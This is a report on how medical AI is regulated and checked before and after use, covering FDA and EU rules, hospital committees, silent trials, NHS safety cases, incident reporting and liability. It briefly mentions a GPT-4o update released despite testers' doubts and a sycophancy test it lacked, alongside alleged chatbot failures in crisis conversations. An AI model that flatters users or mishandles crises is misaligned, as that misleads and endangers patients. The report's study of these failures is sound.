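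A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind its choice would probably be exempt from FDA device review, while one that reads X-rays would not. Sepsis alarms are harder to classify. In 2022, four years after Epic released its sepsis model, the FDA advised that software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a device. In January 2026 the agency loosened a different part of its guidance, allowing some programs to give a doctor a single recommendation without device review.

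Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a medical device helps keep it outside device review. Tools that forecast a patient's costs or length of stay for an insurer generally fall outside that review too, because they are used to allocate money or services, not to diagnose or treat anyone.

The FDA is considering a new framework for AI devices. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's risk. A framework for devices wouldn't cover the software that Congress exempted.

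### Rules in Europe and the US states

The European Union's device rules cover more software. Since 2021, they have generally required an outside body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it is sold, even if a doctor makes the final decision. Many products already on sale under the older rules have until 2027 or 2028 to comply. The EU's AI Act will add duties on data quality, human oversight and monitoring, but these don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

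Since June 2025, medical device makers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The NHS separately requires a safety case, whether or not the software counts as a medical device.

US states have mostly regulated particular uses, as California did with automated refusals of care. In 2025 four states passed laws that affect mental health chatbots:

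| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Bars companies from offering therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks such as scheduling |
| Nevada | Bars companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care |
| Utah | Makes mental health chatbots disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale of users' data |
| California | Since January 2026, makes companion chatbots have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |

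These laws would probably not have prevented most of the alleged failures in crisis conversations. The Illinois and Nevada laws target products offered as therapy, but OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. None of the four laws requires an independent test before release. A company could have the procedure California requires and still not know whether it works 200 messages into a conversation.

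### The hospital AI committee

The hospital is therefore often the first independent reviewer of a tool. ECRI's *AI in Healthcare Applications and the Potential for Preventable Harm* recommends that a committee of administrators, clinicians and IT specialists oversee each tool, from choosing its purpose to monitoring it after launch. The committee should ask the vendor how large and varied the training data were, and have an independent body test the tool on real-world data. The committee can refuse to buy a tool or switch it on, but only at its own hospital.

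The questions a committee asks matter as much as who sits on it. A committee that asked Optum only whether its cost predictions were accurate would have missed the bias.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, wants suppliers to disclose what is in their products, as food makers do on nutrition labels, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also urges hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to stop a tool. Suppose a program that reads X-rays starts missing fractures on a Saturday night. The doctor who notices needs to know whether she can switch it off for the whole department or must wait for a committee meeting on Tuesday. Someone also has to decide when it is safe to turn back on.

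Many hospitals have such a committee, but fewer test their tools thoroughly. ONC, the US government's health IT office, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024. A committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it at 66% of hospitals, according to *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance*, and 82% had checked accuracy. That doesn't mean they had checked every model. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same year's survey to count hospitals that had tested most or all of their predictive models on their own patients' data:

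| Local check of most or all models | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% |
| Bias | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the survey didn't measure how good the checks were. Hospitals may skip them because of cost, a lack of skilled staff, no financial reward or a belief that testing isn't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those in multi-hospital groups. Patients at a low-margin independent hospital are therefore more likely to encounter a tool that nobody has tested there.

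Committees also have more to review each year. The share of hospitals with generative AI built into their record systems rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and 77% used generative AI of some kind (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Hospitals that used AI used it for nine kinds of task on average, and the researchers think such fast adoption probably makes effective oversight harder.

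In 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certificate for responsible use of AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certificate assesses how a hospital governs AI and doesn't evaluate individual products, so a certified hospital could still have a poor sepsis model.

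Hospital committees have no say over insurers' algorithms or the chatbots that patients use at home. They can also miss a new function added by an update to software the hospital already owns.

### The silent trial

A silent trial can uncover a fault that nobody thought to check for. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The hospital had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from training. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients without showing the results to their doctors.

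The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged all 523 kidneys in the trial, including 387 with no blockage. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more blockages on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

The main cause was the image format, because the model had been trained on JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. It caught at least 97% of blockages but still wrongly flagged almost half of the healthy kidneys.

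The silent trial exposed this fault because the model received the same files it would receive in use. A test on more of the hospital's old JPEGs would have missed it.

How long a silent trial must last depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a hospital wants to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

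patients with the condition. At Michigan, where 4.1% of encounters in the test of Epic's version 2 involved sepsis, that means about 6,000 encounters, or roughly three weeks of data. A hospital with the same share of sepsis cases but only 500 encounters a month would need a year. To measure sensitivity equally well in a group that accounts for a tenth of the cases, either hospital would need ten times as long.

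Many silent trials leave out important checks. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported performance metrics such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what clinicians found in the patients. The review found no formal guidelines for running silent trials, but Project CANAIRI is writing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

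Silent trials typically qualify for expedited ethical review by an institutional review board (IRB), according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, though the board must also decide whether the tool is a medical device. The guide recommends testing the tool on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before anyone relies on it.

*Transforming sepsis management* raises the objection that a silent trial can itself be unethical, because the hospital may be hiding useful information. For example, if the tool marks a tumour that the radiologist overlooked and nobody looks at the output for five months, the patient loses five months of treatment. The hospital could have a doctor outside the treating team check urgent disagreements each day, which would make the trial much safer, though slightly less silent.

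A silent trial can't measure automation bias or show whether patients benefit, because clinicians don't see the output. It also works poorly for chatbots, since what a user types next depends on the last reply.

### The clinical safety case in England

A clinical safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular place. In England, NHS standard DCB0129 requires one from makers of health software, and DCB0160 requires one from the hospitals and practices that use it. A clinician with safety training, called the clinical safety officer, leads the work. The team lists what could go wrong, rates how severe and how likely each hazard is, adds controls and rates the remaining risk. An organization shouldn't deploy the system if that risk is unacceptable, but no regulator has to approve the safety case first.

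The reliability of the ratings depends on the evidence behind them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a better way to gather that evidence. An NHS project ran an AI system on chest X-rays without showing radiologists the output, and used the results to prepare its DCB0160 safety case. The hospital's governance team could approve the trial as a service evaluation because it didn't affect patients' care.

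Suppose a similar trial of an AI scribe finds a wrong dose in 1 in 500 notes. A clinic that writes 200 notes a day would average two wrong doses every five days. If the only control is the doctor's check, the safety case should include evidence of how often doctors catch a wrong dose. A team without this evidence can still rate the remaining risk "low", and it may also leave out hazards that nobody on the team imagined.

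### Review of software changes

An update can make earlier tests obsolete. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had had software version updates. The maker usually reviews a change first. A hospital can do its own review if its contract gives it notice of updates and the right to refuse them. Online services often change for every customer at once, so a hospital may be unable to keep the old version.

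A reviewer can run both versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. In an invented example, the old version of a program is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. The new version corrects 30 of the old errors but makes 20 new ones, so it is right in 960 cases, but 20 patients who would have received a correct answer now get a wrong one. If the new errors are missed strokes and the corrected ones were minor, the hospital should reject the update.

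Tessa needed a change review before Cass let it generate its own answers. OpenAI reviewed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o but released it despite some testers' doubts. A change review is much weaker when the people running it also want to launch the product.

Performance can also decline when the software hasn't changed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time as false alarms increased. A hospital that retests a tool only after an update would miss this decline, so it also needs to test on a regular schedule.

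*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership and for rules on retiring old models. It found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or withdraw models in practice.

### Incident reporting

Incident reports come too late to stop a release, but they can protect later patients. In August 2026 ECRI extended its reporting network, which dates from 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report confidentially and for free. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI warns manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. Reporting is voluntary, and ECRI can't order anyone to withdraw a product.

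A shared reporting system can find faults too rare for one hospital or clinic to recognize. Suppose an AI scribe makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 notes. A clinic that writes 5,000 notes a year sees about one case every two years and may dismiss it as a fluke. Two hundred such clinics see about 100 cases a year. Even if they report only a tenth of those cases, investigators get ten similar reports a year about the same product.

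People can only report errors they notice. In ECRI's survey, 31% of respondents had encountered AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. That so many were unsure suggests that many errors are never reported. ECRI (2026) also ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its top ten patient safety concerns for the year. Incident reports would almost certainly have missed the bias in Optum's algorithm, because a Black patient who wasn't offered extra care had no way of knowing that an equally ill White patient had been offered it.

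The reports that do arrive are often about malfunctions with no known injury. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of those reports, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses.

ECRI is also trying to measure performance directly. In November 2026, Schabacker said that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use, and that it was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable. If the project records how often hospitals use each device, it could provide the usage figures that the FDA's adverse event reports lack.

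### The cases compared

For each main case, the table lists a missing check and a process that could have run it. The chances in the last column are judgements based on how each fault was discovered. Some of the faults are still allegations.

| Case | Missing check | Process | Did the law require it at the time? | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optum's care-management algorithm | Comparing how ill Black and White patients with the same score were | Hospital AI committee | No | High if the committee asked about illness, low if it asked about cost |
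| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | Counting only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis | Silent trial | No | High |
| Watson for Oncology | Comparing its advice with doctors' advice on real patients' records | Hospital AI committee | No | High for common errors, lower for rare ones |
| TruDi | Comparing the system with its AI switched on and off | Review of software changes | In part: the maker judges whether a change needs clearance | Unclear |
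| Annie's false diabetes diagnosis | Matching each summary to the original letter | Clinical safety case | Yes, but not this particular check | About even |
| ChatGPT's alleged advice to Scott Winters | Testing emergencies that emerge in long conversations | Independent test before release | No | Moderate |
| Tessa | Testing the newly generated answers | Review of software changes | No | High |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Testing for sycophancy | Review of software changes | No | High with that test; OpenAI's review without it failed |
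| nH Predict | Checking whether staff treat the forecast as a limit | Audit by the insurer or Medicare | No | Moderate |
| Arkansas home-care software | Comparing its results with nurses' assessments | Silent trial | No, though the state had to give public notice | High |
| Koko | Asking people in distress for consent first | IRB | Probably not | High |
| Royal Free and DeepMind | Telling patients how the hospital would use their records | Data protection review | The duty to tell patients applied | High |

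TruDi is hard to judge because nobody has established that its AI caused any injury. If the instruments or the older tracking software were at fault, even the best review of the AI would not have prevented the injuries. If adding the AI disturbed the tracking, Acclarent might have found the fault by replaying recordings of past operations with the AI on and off and comparing the displayed positions. With 200 recordings, it would have had an 87% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 operation in 100, but only an 18% chance if the fault occurs in 1 in 1,000. The review would still have been worth doing, because it is inexpensive and could have ruled out the more frequent faults.

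Review could easily have failed in Annie's case. The NHS already required a safety case for this kind of software. A competent team would have listed a false diagnosis as a hazard, and would probably have named staff checks of each summary as the control. Even with this seemingly reasonable control, if a practice processed 25,000 letters a year, 1% of the summaries contained a serious fabrication and staff caught 95% of those, 12 or 13 false summaries would still enter patients' records each year.

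A more demanding safety officer might have asked what happens when the person checking gets distracted, and insisted that the software block any diagnosis missing from the original letter. The standards leave that decision to the safety officer and the organization, so it depends on how sceptical they are and how much time they have.

### What thorough testing took in Sweden

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening is an example of more complete evidence. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. The researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In the first group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the second, an AI program scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

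The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. These include cancers that the screening missed. Counting them is a better test than counting the cancers found at screening, because a program can find more by picking up slow tumours that would never have caused trouble.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. This difference could be due to chance, but the result made a large increase unlikely. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut reading work by 44%.

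The researchers began enrolling women in April 2021 and published interim results in 2023, but the answer took almost five years because they had to wait two years after each woman's screening to count interval cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths, and despite its size, it couldn't establish whether AI reduces interval cancers. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction, researchers would need nearly 600,000 women in each group.

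If the detection rates apply elsewhere, AI-supported screening would find about 67 more cancers among every 1,000 women who have cancer. Women screened without it during the five-year delay missed that benefit. But in 2021 nobody knew whether AI would help, and if it had missed more cancers, adopting it early would have harmed apparently healthy women who had come for a routine check.

The tested version was several years old by the time the final results came out. A hospital that buys a newer version needs a change review to know whether the evidence still applies.

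### Whether review reduces harm

There is good evidence that reviews can find faults, but much less that they prevent injuries. The Toronto silent trial showed that a model was useless before doctors relied on it. Devices without clinical validation have had more recalls, though other differences between devices explain part of that link.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 77 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare organizations. Many had limited use in practice, and the reviewers called for studies of their effects. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that evidence that governance reduces patient harm "remains limited".

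A review can also give false reassurance, as Supply Ontario's approval of error-prone AI scribes and Penda's internal check of its assistant both showed.

A large hospital group could measure the effect of review by requiring silent trials at its hospitals one by one, in random order. It would count the tools each hospital rejected or repaired, and the serious AI errors that reached patients before and after the requirement began. It would have to search for errors the same way throughout, since a hospital that starts looking harder will find more.

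### The case against more review

Review costs money, delays useful tools, and sometimes rejects them. Suppose hospitals want to introduce 100 tools, of which 80 would each prevent ten injuries a year and 20 would each cause ten. A review rejects 16 of the harmful tools but also 8 of the useful ones. If the review caused no delay, it would prevent 160 injuries a year but allow 80 that the rejected useful tools would have prevented, so patients would still be better off.

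If the review holds up every tool for six months, the 72 useful tools that pass would prevent 360 fewer injuries in the first year, while delaying the four harmful ones would avoid 20. Patients would have 260 more injuries that year than with no review, and the yearly gain of 80 would take more than three further years to make up for that. But if half of the tools were harmful, the same review would prevent a net 175 injuries in the first year. Nobody knows the real proportion of harmful tools, and it probably differs between scheduling tools and programs that recommend cancer drugs.

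This is a strong argument against putting every tool through a trial like the Swedish one, but a much weaker one against short tests, such as comparing Optum's scores with how sick patients were or running Whisper on silent audio. A sensible system would start with these and reserve long trials for tools that could do serious harm.

If every hospital had to run its own silent trial, large hospital groups could afford it, but a small rural hospital might give up a tool that would have helped its patients. Schabacker suggests that buyers look for hospitals that already use the tool and have similar patients, staffing and ways of working. Those hospitals' results could shorten a local test but can't fully replace it, as the different cut-offs for Epic's second version showed.

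### Liability and the incentive to test

The parties best able to test a tool don't always pay when it harms someone. In Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said the healthcare provider is liable in most US states. Bettelheim reported on an Alabama case over a death involving heart-screening software, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer with that protection has less reason to pay for tests, while a doctor who carries the risk usually can't test the software. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended, and for developers to carry liability insurance. It wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible when they require doctors to use a tool that causes harm.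 *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the AMA's view that vendors, health systems and physicians have distinct duties. The AMA also objects to contract terms on indemnification, which decide who covers whose legal costs, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026). Moving more liability to developers and hospitals would give them a stronger reason to test, and insurers could charge less for tested tools. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has already obtained malpractice insurance. But the AMA speaks for doctors, and a complete shield from liability would weaken their incentive to question a bad recommendation. Developers who face large claims might also withdraw useful tools, or raise their prices beyond what small hospitals can pay.
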